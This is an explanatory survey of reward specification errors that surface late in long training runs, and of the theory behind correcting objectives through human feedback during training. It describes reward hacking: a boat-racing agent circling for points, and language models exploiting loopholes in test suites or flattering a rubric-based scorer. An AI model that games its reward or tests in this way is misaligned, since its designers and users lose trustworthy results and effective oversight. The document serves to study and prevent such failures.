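# Long training runs, late-discovered reward errors, and human feedback during training

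## Why a late check on a fixed objective is a problem

In interactive feedback, people, or automated models standing in for them, judge a machine-learning system's behaviour during training, and their judgements change what it learns. Advocates offer this as a solution to a common problem with long training runs. Designers usually choose an objective, train a system on it for days or weeks, and judge the result afterwards. If the objective was wrong, every hour of training has pushed the system further toward behaviour nobody wanted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the underlying difficulty in 1960, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed feedback during training as a solution between 2016 and 2018. How well it works depends largely on how often people can check the system compared with how fast it changes.

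### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a score instead of worked examples. The system observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system slightly so that actions that tended to precede high rewards become more likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. Training changes the system's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose what to do. A system acting under such a policy is called an agent. A training run is one continuous stretch of this process, from a starting policy to the policy that the designers evaluate or release.

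Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers who train a system on a score need to be able to rate solutions but don't need to know one, so the system can end up better at the task than they are. But the score has to stand for everything the designers care about. The true objective is what they want, whether or not they can write it down, but they train the system on a proxy objective, such as the points in a game or the share of software tests that a program passes. The proxy can also be a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict which behaviour people prefer.

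A reward specification error is a difference between the proxy and the true objective that changes which behaviour scores best. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, uses a broader definition, counting a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. Many such misrankings do no damage, since it hardly matters if a proxy swaps two behaviours that are both bad. When the wrong behaviour scores best, the result is reward hacking, in which the policy scores well on the proxy through behaviour the designers did not want.

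The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. On average it scored 20 percent higher than human players on the proxy, the game's points, but it achieved nothing on the true objective because it never finished the course.

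The researchers had also included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. The benchmark therefore had the same flaw as the training objective. Its results would have ranked the agent above a human racer, and someone had to watch the boat to see that the score was misleading.

### The argument

The case for interactive feedback rests on seven premises.

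1. Designers cannot write the true objective down in full, so they train on a proxy.
2. Some proxies contain a reward specification error, and designers cannot reliably tell beforehand which ones.
3. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores best on the proxy, and enough training turns the error into behaviour.
4. The bad behaviour often appears, or becomes noticeable, only late in a run.
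5. The cost grows with the time between the error taking effect and somebody correcting it.
6. Reviewers (the people or automated models who judge behaviour during training) can recognise the fault when they see it.
7. Their judgements can change the objective, and the changed objective can change the policy, before the cost becomes large.

Reward specification errors will do less damage if reviewers judge and correct during the run than if they check once at the end.

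The first five premises describe a problem but don't establish whether reviewers can do anything about it. Someone could accept all five and decide to train for less time, or to test harder before release. The dispute is mostly about whether reviewers recognise faults and whether their corrections work. The argument also has an internal tension, because if bad behaviour appears only late, reviewers who look early have nothing to correct. If a fault emerges suddenly near the end, frequent checks are useful at that point, but most of the earlier ones are useless.

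Not every reward error leads to bad behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, blood-glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of increasing capability on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. The true reward fell as the agents grew more capable for five of the nine proxies, but not for the other four. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so it is hard to predict failures from how good a proxy looks.

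### Why errors surface late

A flaw in the objective has no effect until the policy is competent enough to exploit it. For example, a boat-racing agent has to learn to steer before it can circle a lagoon for points. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the true objective was based on commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stayed stopped on the ramp, which kept the highway fast but left their own passengers stuck. This comparison varied network size, so it is only an analogy for longer training. Pan and colleagues did vary training length on the game Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training lowered the true reward.

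Language models show the same sequence. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing a test suite with three deliberate loopholes. A complete test suite, not used in training, supplied the true score. The proxy score climbed to 0.86, while the true score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. A reviewer who checked only at step 100 would have missed the decline.

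How quickly a policy learns to exploit the flaw also depends on its earlier training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models first trained on about 15,600 examples, 1.2 percent of which demonstrated the hack. They began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero but learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps, and the rate peaked at 80 to 90 percent in two of them. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, had the same initial training but hardly hacked at all.

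Engineers usually follow a run on a chart of average reward per step, but that reward is the proxy, so the line rises whether the policy is improving or hacking the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes a case in which the training score was about 0.50 at step 1,000 while accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. The team first had to rule out the limit on the model's output length as the cause. They doubled the limit, the collapse came back, and they concluded that the reward was at fault. Their text says the two curves diverged at step 1,302, although their own table already labels step 1,000 as hacking, so even with both curves, identifying the moment of failure took some interpretation. The team could see the problem only because they had a second measure, which designers lack when they have no usable stand-in for the true objective.

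Evaluation at the end can miss faults because evaluators look at only a sample of episodes. Suppose one episode in a hundred shows the fault. An evaluator who inspects 50 episodes at random will miss it with probability 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 percent, and must inspect about 300 to bring that chance below 5 percent. A blatant fault, like the boat's, is obvious from a single look. Scale makes the sampling problem worse. Roy observes that reinforcement-learning projects often run hundreds of experiments in parallel and that nobody can inspect each agent's behaviour by hand.

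It is hard to know when to check for reward hacking. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack, which is already rather late for a warning. The same starting policy reached that point at very different steps under different training recipes, and even repeated runs of one recipe can diverge. Different faults also appear at different times. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the reward came from scoring answers against a rubric, policies learned early to exploit the scorer's bias toward a certain tone or vocabulary, and later learned to praise their own answers. A reviewer can therefore infer little about the next fault from a clean result for one fault at one step.

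### Three kinds of long loop

People who complain of a "long loop" between setting an objective and correcting it may mean elapsed time, the number of updates to the policy, or the length of each task. A loop can be long by one of these measures and short by another. For example, a fast simulator can fit an enormous number of updates into an afternoon, while training a physical robot may take weeks for far fewer.

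The number and size of the updates between checks determine how far the policy can drift. A reviewer who checks once a day has a different job if the run makes 20 updates overnight than if it makes 20,000. In Beigi and colleagues' programming run, the hacking rate climbed toward its ceiling of about 65 percent over the final sixty steps, so a check every hundred steps could have missed the whole climb. The two quantities to compare are the checking interval, which is the time between opportunities for people to inspect the behaviour and change the objective or stop the run, and the rate of optimisation, which is how fast training changes the behaviour or its effects on the world. Theoretical work expresses the condition linking them as an inequality.

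Long tasks raise a different problem, because a single score at the end can hide faults in the middle. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports on software agents that work through many steps before receiving a reward. If an agent made invalid moves, the surrounding software corrected them, and the agent then succeeded, the reward made the invalid moves more likely too. The engineers changed the rule so that a run with duplicate tool calls, invalid formats or an exhausted budget earned zero. A smaller problem remained because a lenient parser could repair malformed output before the new rule inspected it, so they had to check the raw output as well. Checking the final score more often would have revealed neither problem, and someone had to read what happened inside a task to find them.

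### Wiener's two time scales

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses lateness in the sense of elapsed time. It disputes the assumption that a machine must stay open to human correction because people made it. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but they could reach that understanding long after it had finished its task. Human criticism therefore "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant," even if people have a working way to correct the machine.

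His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from a large stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Output is the proxy, a solvent business is the true objective, and the checking interval is the time the owner takes to notice his inventory. This can happen even if the machinery isn't very intelligent, as long as it produces bottles faster than the owner learns of the problem.

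Wiener argued that the power to intervene in a machine's operation, such as with an off switch, is of little use to someone who does not know when to use it. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he does not feel where his limbs are. He concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. Interactive feedback is meant to let people interfere efficiently during training, so that designers need not get the purpose right the first time.

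Most of Wiener's examples concern machines at work, and extending them to machines in training is a later reading, though a fair one. He did discuss programs that learn, and noted that a checkers program could outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because a training run in a simulator is usually reversible and doesn't leave behind a warehouse of bottles.

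### What lateness costs

Finding an error in a fixed objective late can cause three problems. The first is wasted computing, because the designers discard a run and pay for another. The second is harm during training, which arises only when the learning system acts on the world. Designers can restart a simulator, but a robot in training can injure someone nearby, and an assistant that learns on live accounts can send an email it shouldn't have. The third is harm to users after release, if nobody noticed that the policy was faulty. Pan and colleagues cite YouTube, where optimising for watch time reduced users' satisfaction.

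Some of these problems are stronger reasons than others for giving feedback during training. Correcting an error earlier clearly saves computing, which is worthwhile if the reviewers cost less than the computing they save. A check before release prevents harm after release just as well, if it finds the fault, so feedback during training has an advantage there only if reviewers see things along the way that a final evaluation would miss. Harm during training is the strongest reason to check early, although reviewers who judge what has already happened cannot prevent the first occurrence.

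### Watching, stopping and correcting

Several other practices resemble the remedy. The mildest is monitoring. Pan and colleagues propose automatic detectors that compare a policy with a trusted one and flag it when its behaviour departs too far, but this leaves the objective unchanged, and the policy goes on learning from it. Stopping the run limits the damage but also leaves the objective unchanged, so a new run on it will tend toward the same behaviour.

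Designers can instead repair the reward between runs, which is ordinary engineering practice. Roy describes this as a loop of characterising the behaviour, writing a reward for it, training, and evaluating. Each pass requires a full training run. To measure how many runs this could take, he gave an agent a navigation task with up to three side conditions, such as keeping out of lava 99 percent of the time, and tried seven penalty weights for each condition. With two conditions, 2 of 49 runs produced an agent that met both and still navigated well. With three conditions, none of 343 did. Roy was arguing for an alternative method, and an experienced engineer would search more efficiently than a grid does, but the number of possible combinations still multiplies with each added condition.

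Repairs to a reward function can also fail when training runs longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct faulty proxies, then trained fresh policies on the corrected versions. Most of the corrections still worked, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task the policy deteriorated when training ran substantially longer than it had during the repair. The simplest explanation is that a correction covers the behaviour people saw while making it, and a policy that trains for longer can develop behaviour they didn't see.

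With interactive feedback, unlike all of these, the run continues and its objective changes. Reviewers judge what the current policy does, their judgements alter the reward, and the policy learns from the altered reward. The feedback may arrive continuously throughout the run or periodically, in batches between stages. One-time feedback, which people give only before policy training begins, is not interactive, because nobody has yet seen what the policy will do with it. Roy describes interactive feedback as editing the reward function on the fly while the agent's behaviour takes form.

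Correcting the reward partway through training can change what a policy does without removing what it has learned, which is one reason to correct early. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was hacking its reward to the true score mid-run, the visible hacking subsided. But the model could still explain how to exploit the old tests, and hacking rebounded quickly once the flawed reward returned.

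### From a remark to a research programme

OpenAI's 2016 post on the boat race offers an early version of the proposal, suggesting that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have kept the agent from going round in circles. The post reports no experiment to support this. It lists human feedback alongside learning from demonstrations and carrying over common sense from similar games.

Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, developed the idea into a research programme. It proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback while using that model to train the agent. Agents of that period could take weeks of real time to learn an Atari game, and no person could score every move, but a reward model that generalises from a modest number of human judgements can score the rest.

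Keeping both processes running matters because a finished reward model is another fixed proxy. When researchers froze one and trained a new agent on it in three Atari games, the predicted score rose while the actual game score fell sharply. One-time feedback had failed similarly in Pong, where an agent learned to keep the rally going instead of winning the point. Leike and colleagues argue that if feedback continues, the user can spot and correct attempts to exploit the reward model, and the model stays accurate on the situations the agent now visits.

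Leike and colleagues acknowledged that feedback on the agent's behaviour is reactive, so for outcomes that must never happen they looked to other tools, including feedback on hypothetical situations and blocks on certain actions. Their approach also assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. It depends heavily on the second assumption, because a reviewer who cannot tell a good result from a plausible bad one will teach the reward model to prefer plausible bad ones, and more frequent feedback will only teach it faster. Leike and colleagues called it an open question whether improving the reward model can overcome exploitation of its errors in practice, and arguably the greatest weakness of the approach.

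### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of study tests the whole argument. Mathematical results can establish how much optimizing a fixed proxy may worsen the true outcome and how often someone must correct the proxy, given assumptions about the proxy and the learner, but they cannot show that a real training run meets those assumptions. In games and robot simulations, the experimenter knows the true score and can hide it from the agent, so researchers can measure exactly how results differ between one-time and interactive feedback. But these systems are much simpler than the ones that cause most concern. Experiments with language models are closer to current practice, but their "true" score often comes from a longer test suite or a stronger model, so it is another proxy.

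Many of these experiments replace the human with a program that gives consistent answers at any hour. Studies of human teachers show how much feedback people give and how their judgements shift as the learner improves. To find out whether reviewers recognise faults, experimenters need a separate test in which they plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Surveys and reports from working systems can show that engineers intervene during long runs and what prompted them to. These sources seldom include a comparable run without intervention, so they are better evidence of what engineers do than of whether it helped.

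## Theory: what a fixed objective costs and how often it must be corrected

Wiener's bottle factory shows that a fixed target can ruin an owner who checks on it too late, but not when this must happen or how often he would need to check. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions for both in a mathematical model. If an objective leaves out something people value and never changes, then under fairly general conditions a system that keeps optimising it eventually makes people worse off. If people can replace the objective at regular intervals, the system can keep making them better off, as long as it doesn't change too much between checks.

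### A model of an incomplete objective

The model has a human, who stands for any designer, and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The human cares about L numerical attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A utility function U combines the attributes into a single score, the true objective. Resources are limited, so the robot cannot raise every attribute at once. A constraint function C, which also rises with every attribute, measures how much a state of the world uses up, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

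The human cannot write down all of U, so the robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot then changes the world continuously, within the constraint, until the proxy reaches its maximum or grows without limit. The human knows nothing else about how the robot behaves. The model therefore covers one kind of reward specification error, in which the proxy omits something that matters. The harm occurs because the robot takes resources away from the omitted attributes.

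Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The scarce resources are users' attention and space on the screen.

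### Why a fixed proxy eventually does harm

According to Theorem 1, if the robot's changes settle to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the final state would not have been the proxy's maximum.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be acceptable or the gains might outweigh the losses. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it is one. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of possible states at least as good as u must be compact. Here that amounts to the set being bounded, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any u and any proxy that omits an attribute, there is a floor for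 that attribute low enough that full optimisation drives true utility down to u or below.

In the proof, one of the possible states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set. But the robot can beat that score by lowering an omitted attribute a little further and using the freed resources to raise the proxy, if the floor leaves room. A robot that raises the proxy to its maximum must therefore pass that score, and every possible state with a higher score has utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, there is some proxy and some path on which true utility keeps returning to a given level.

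The condition fails if people value two attributes equally and the attributes trade one for one at any level, because the robot can keep swapping one for the other without changing the total. It holds when swaps get worse the further they go. By Proposition 1, it is sufficient that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms for each attribute, that the benefit per unit of resource shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows, and that the resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit never approach zero. Such diminishing returns seem common among the things people care about, but it is less obvious how often an omitted attribute can fall far enough to produce arbitrarily bad results.

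Theorem 2 holds for every path the robot might take to the proxy's maximum, so it still applies if the algorithm is gentler or cleverer. But it doesn't establish when true utility starts to fall, and a run that stops early may end while the proxy and true utility are still rising together.

### A worked example

The following constructed example uses the recommender system's utility function and constraint. A is advertising revenue, B is engagement quality, C is content diversity and D is community well-being. True utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four numbers can sum to at most 100, and in this version no attribute can go below 0. The system starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. Its proxy is A + B, so it raises A and B by 1 unit a day each and takes the resources equally from C and D.

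| Day | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 6.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility peaks at 20 on day 4, which is the highest total the constraint allows, and ends at 14.1, lower than it began. Overshooting the peak by 1 unit loses about 0.5, while overshooting by 2 loses 4. The second unit loses much more because the constraint is on squares. Raising A and B from 5 to 6 takes 1.3 units from each of C and D, but raising them from 6 to 7 takes 2.7.

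The zero floor limits the loss in this example, whereas the unbounded loss of Theorem 2 requires arbitrarily low floors. A squared constraint would not suit floors below zero, because pushing a negative attribute further down would use up resources instead of freeing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy in their version, and each pair eventually left the designers worse off than at the start, so the loss does not depend on choosing A and B.

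### Letting the human change the proxy

In the interactive version of the model, the human gets a turn every δ units of time (the checking interval). On each turn, the human sees the state's history so far, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. A fixed objective is the special case in which the human always keeps the same proxy.

The human's turns don't guarantee any gain if the robot can take any action that raises the proxy. Before the human's next turn, the robot could slightly increase an included attribute while destroying a huge amount of an omitted one. The recommender, for example, could eliminate content diversity for almost no extra revenue. The most the human can guarantee against such a robot is a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately (Proposition 3).

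Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. Formally, it never moves to a state if another possible state scores at least as well on the proxy, changes no attribute by more and changes at least one by less. An efficient recommender can still sacrifice diversity, but only to get more revenue or engagement.

The human also needs a way to choose which attributes to include in the proxy. The sensitivity of an attribute s is the extra utility from raising it slightly, divided by the extra resources this uses, (∂U/∂s) ÷ (∂C/∂s). In the worked example it equals 1/(2s). At the start it is 1/2 for A and B and 1/14 for C and D, so a unit of resource adds seven times as much utility when used on A or B as on C or D. At the peak all four sensitivities are equal, and after it, C and D have higher sensitivities than A and B.

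In Theorem 3, the human puts the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy and scores them with the true utility function, holding the omitted attributes fixed at their current values. If those J attributes are strictly more sensitive than the rest, then close enough to the current state, any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility. This is because an efficient robot moves each unit of resource from a place where it does less good to one where it does more, and the gain is proportional to the distance moved. The error from ignoring changes in the sensitivities along the way grows with the square of the distance, so for short moves the gain is larger.

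Hadfield-Menell put this less formally in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021). He said that if people can update a proxy fast enough, it only has "to provide local directions of improvement" and doesn't have to define what they want in the long run.

### Speed times interval

If the state never changes faster than ε per unit of time, it can move at most ε × δ between two checks. Write r for the distance from the current state to the edge of the region in which proxy gains are true gains. Proposition 4 then guarantees improvement from one check to the next as long as

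ε × δ < r.

Only the product of the speed and the interval matters, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. Suppose people check the system in the worked example every three days. They first find it at (4, 4, 5.8, 5.8), shortly before the peak. If the system ran twice as fast, or if people checked every six days at the original speed, they would first find it at (7, 7, 1, 1), with true utility back at 16. By this reasoning, a team that doubles its training speed without changing its review schedule in effect halves its oversight.

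The safe distance also shrinks as true utility rises. At the start of the example, the system can raise A and B by almost 6 units each before true utility falls back to its starting level. From (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) it can raise them by only 3.4 units each before true utility falls back to its level at that point, and from (4, 4, 5.8, 5.8) by 1.8. At the peak the safe distance is zero. Checks that were frequent enough early on are therefore too infrequent near the best state, and people have to check more often, slow the system down or stop it. These figures are for one path, and the theorem's region may be smaller because it has to be safe for every efficient path.

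Sensible corrections can cancel each other out if they are made too rarely. Suppose people check every six days and each time choose the two attributes that matter most then. On day 6 these are C and D, so they change the proxy to C + D. If the system raises C and D as fast as it had raised A and B, it is back at (1, 1, 7, 7) on day 12. True utility is 16 at every check, although the system passes through the best possible state once between each check and the next.

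A fast schedule can also stall short of the best state, because the guarantee no longer holds once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. For example, suppose A, B and C are each at 3.46 and D is at 8, which gives a true utility of 18.4. The human wants to take resources from D, but the proxy can include only two of the other three attributes, and the robot may take the resources from the third. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining interaction with a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. If the human names the most and the least sensitive attribute at each check, the state converges to the best possible one (Proposition 5). They acknowledge that such a robot would be hard to build, since it would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

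### What the human has to know

The human in this model cannot write down a full objective, but on every turn sees the level of all L attributes and knows which of them matter most. This assumption is reasonable when designers left an attribute out because it was hard to define but easy to recognise, such as whether a boat is racing properly, but much less reasonable when they left it out because they could not measure it. For example, the recommender's designers would have to notice when community well-being had become more important than revenue, even though well-being is the attribute they find hardest to observe.

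Frequent checks do not make up for a wrong judgement about what matters most. If people chose C + D at the start of the worked example, true utility would immediately begin to fall from 16 toward 14.1. A shorter interval between checks would limit the loss, because they could discover their mistake sooner, but the choice would reduce true utility at any interval.

The condition also depends on two numbers that the human may not know, the size of the safe region and a limit on the robot's speed. Theorem 3 proves that the region exists but doesn't give its size. Progress on the proxy is a poor guide to the robot's speed. In the example, someone who watched only the proxy would see a constant pace, because A and B rise by 1 unit a day, while C and D each fall by 0.2 on the first day and 2.7 on the sixth. Even if people knew both numbers, the hours they have for reviewing would limit how short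 δ could be. If the condition required a shorter δ than that, they could satisfy it only by slowing the system.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that their solution works only if the robot does not hinder the human's ability to change the proxy. In their model, the off switch and the human's judgement are always reliable, whereas some real systems can influence the feedback they learn from.

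In the model, the robot can also put back whatever it has taken, so a correction can always undo earlier damage. *Low stakes alignment*, an essay on a simplified version of the alignment problem, explicitly makes a similar assumption. It defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect more data and retrain the system. This rules out systems that can quickly corrupt their training or seize resources. The definition is informally similar to the speed-times-interval condition, since harm has to build up more slowly than people can respond. If a single action can do lasting damage, a check afterwards comes too late, however short the interval between checks.

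### From a changing world to a training run

The model describes a robot that changes the world while people watch. Training in a simulator changes only a policy, so the condition does not directly apply. To apply it, we could define the state as the policy's behaviour, measured by how much of each attribute the policy would deliver if someone used it now. Training updates then replace units of time, ε becomes the largest change in behaviour per update, and δ becomes the number of updates between checks. Under this interpretation, Proposition 4 requires someone to review the policy before its behaviour leaves the region where the proxy is reliable.

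Some of these assumptions hold better than others for training runs. Reversibility holds well, because engineers can save copies of a policy and go back to them. The resource constraint is looser, because a policy early in training is usually bad at everything and can improve on several attributes at once. Trade-offs begin later, which fits the observation that reward errors tend to surface late. Efficiency is doubtful, because an update can damage a useful ability without improving the proxy score. A speed limit is also doubtful, because behaviour can change abruptly, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' programming run.

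Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the translation by measuring distances between policies directly. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later moments. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward rises fastest. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true objective's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can go no further in that direction, so it moves along the face, which can lead it away from the true objective.

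They tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly chosen true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Under Theorem 2 the decline is inevitable, and the results probably differ because the assumptions do. The proxies in these experiments were distorted versions of the true reward and did not systematically omit an attribute that competes for resources. Training in these environments also leads to the best policy for the proxy, which may still be a good policy by the true reward.

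Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. Suppose designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ. They can safely continue while

proxy gain ÷ distance moved ≥ sin θ × size of the proxy reward.

The size of the proxy reward is its length as a vector, which is also the fastest rate at which the proxy could rise per unit of distance. With a bound of 30 degrees, designers would stop the system when the proxy rose at less than half that rate. In the worked example, if the four attributes serve as the coordinates, the angle between A + B and A + B + C + D is 45 degrees, and the rule stops the system on day 4, exactly at the peak. Designers who wrongly believed the angle was at most 30 degrees would let it run until just after day 5.

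In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it halts training as soon as any objective within the angle could decline, even if the true objective would still improve. If the true angle is larger than the designers' bound, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy can do as badly as one trained without the rule.

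The rule gives designers who use interactive feedback an alternative to checking at fixed intervals. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a rough estimate of the true reward, use the rule to tell when they need more information about it, then refine the estimate and continue training. This would concentrate human effort on the moments when uncertainty about the proxy matters, though designers would still need a reliable bound on the error in their estimate. The researchers did only initial work on the idea.

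### When nobody revises the objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information designers would have to supply in advance to make a fixed objective safe. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. Such an objective lets designers reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also puts no limit on the methods used.

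They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes, which is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is a very capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward function, which is far worse because it rearranges the world to pursue something nobody wants. Any result below a chosen threshold between the two counts as a catastrophe. On this definition, the danger comes from competence, since an incompetent agent with a bad objective cannot achieve much.

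Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true objective that the proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D.

Each outcome has some chance of being attainable by a capable agent, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these chances. The other factor, D, is a statistical measure of how far the threshold lies above the arbitrary-reward baseline, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by p matters because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so identifying one safe outcome isn't enough. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, they need to identify about a million safe outcomes.

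Marklund and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An outcome is the full history of the agent's observations, which might take terabytes to specify, and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses, and the bound is very sensitive to them. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and p at one in a million, the formula requires only about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

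The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. The researchers extend it to the case where designers' preferences generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and not at all between groups. Human preferences probably have much more structure than that, which reward models are designed to exploit.

Their alternative is to limit the agent's capability. They prove that however few bits designers can supply, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation does better than the uninformed baseline, given a mild condition on the policies at that baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law. In practice, developers limit optimisation by stopping a run early or by penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point. The theorem doesn't give the right amount of optimisation or the size of the benefit, and the limits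 also restrict how useful the system can be.

The result does not cover objectives that people revise. Marklund and colleagues write in their abstract that it applies to any objective from modern industrial development, but their theory assumes that designers specify the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. This matters because designers need a long list of contingencies only if they cannot see which outcomes the agent can bring about. Reviewers who watch the agent can focus on the outcomes it is approaching. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to work better than a fixed proxy, but they leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. Their agent also selects its policy in a single step, so the model has no interval between checks to vary.

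### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A proxy can contain everything that matters and still fail because of a small error in one number. In the boat race, hitting targets was meant as a means of getting round the course, but the game rewarded it as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied this kind of mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish a state's reward, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also counts the rewards an ideal agent could expect later. A proxy conflates the two if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals (1 − β) × reward + β × value for some 0 < β ≤ 1.

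Their example has three states. The agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0 until it gets a chance to move to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward and after which it returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on. The worst policy reaches the intermediate state and stays there, for an average reward of −1 per step.

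Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent waits 1,000 steps on average for its chance. A full cycle takes 1,002 steps, so always moving on earns about 0.1 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 0.11 instead of −1, an error of just over 1 compared with the goal's 100. Under the proxy, staying in that state earns 0.11 per step, which is more than the cycle earns, so the best policy for the proxy is the worst for the true objective. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment, for any fixed degree of conflation, optimizing the proxy gives this worst result once the goal's reward is large enough and the wait for it long enough.

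Human feedback can itself introduce this error. People comparing two short clips of behaviour often prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. The usual method of training a reward model assumes they judge only what happens in the clips. The researchers show that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, the model learns the value of each state as if it were the reward. In the three-state example, the policy then stays at the intermediate state. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

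More feedback of this kind would not correct the error, because the proof already assumes unlimited data. Taking the comparisons from the current policy's behaviour would not help either, as long as they still connected all the states. But the proof also assumes that people judge each state by what an ideal agent would do next. Reviewers who had watched the agent sit at the intermediate state might stop crediting that state for a goal the agent never reaches, which is one way interactive feedback could correct an error that one-time feedback cannot.

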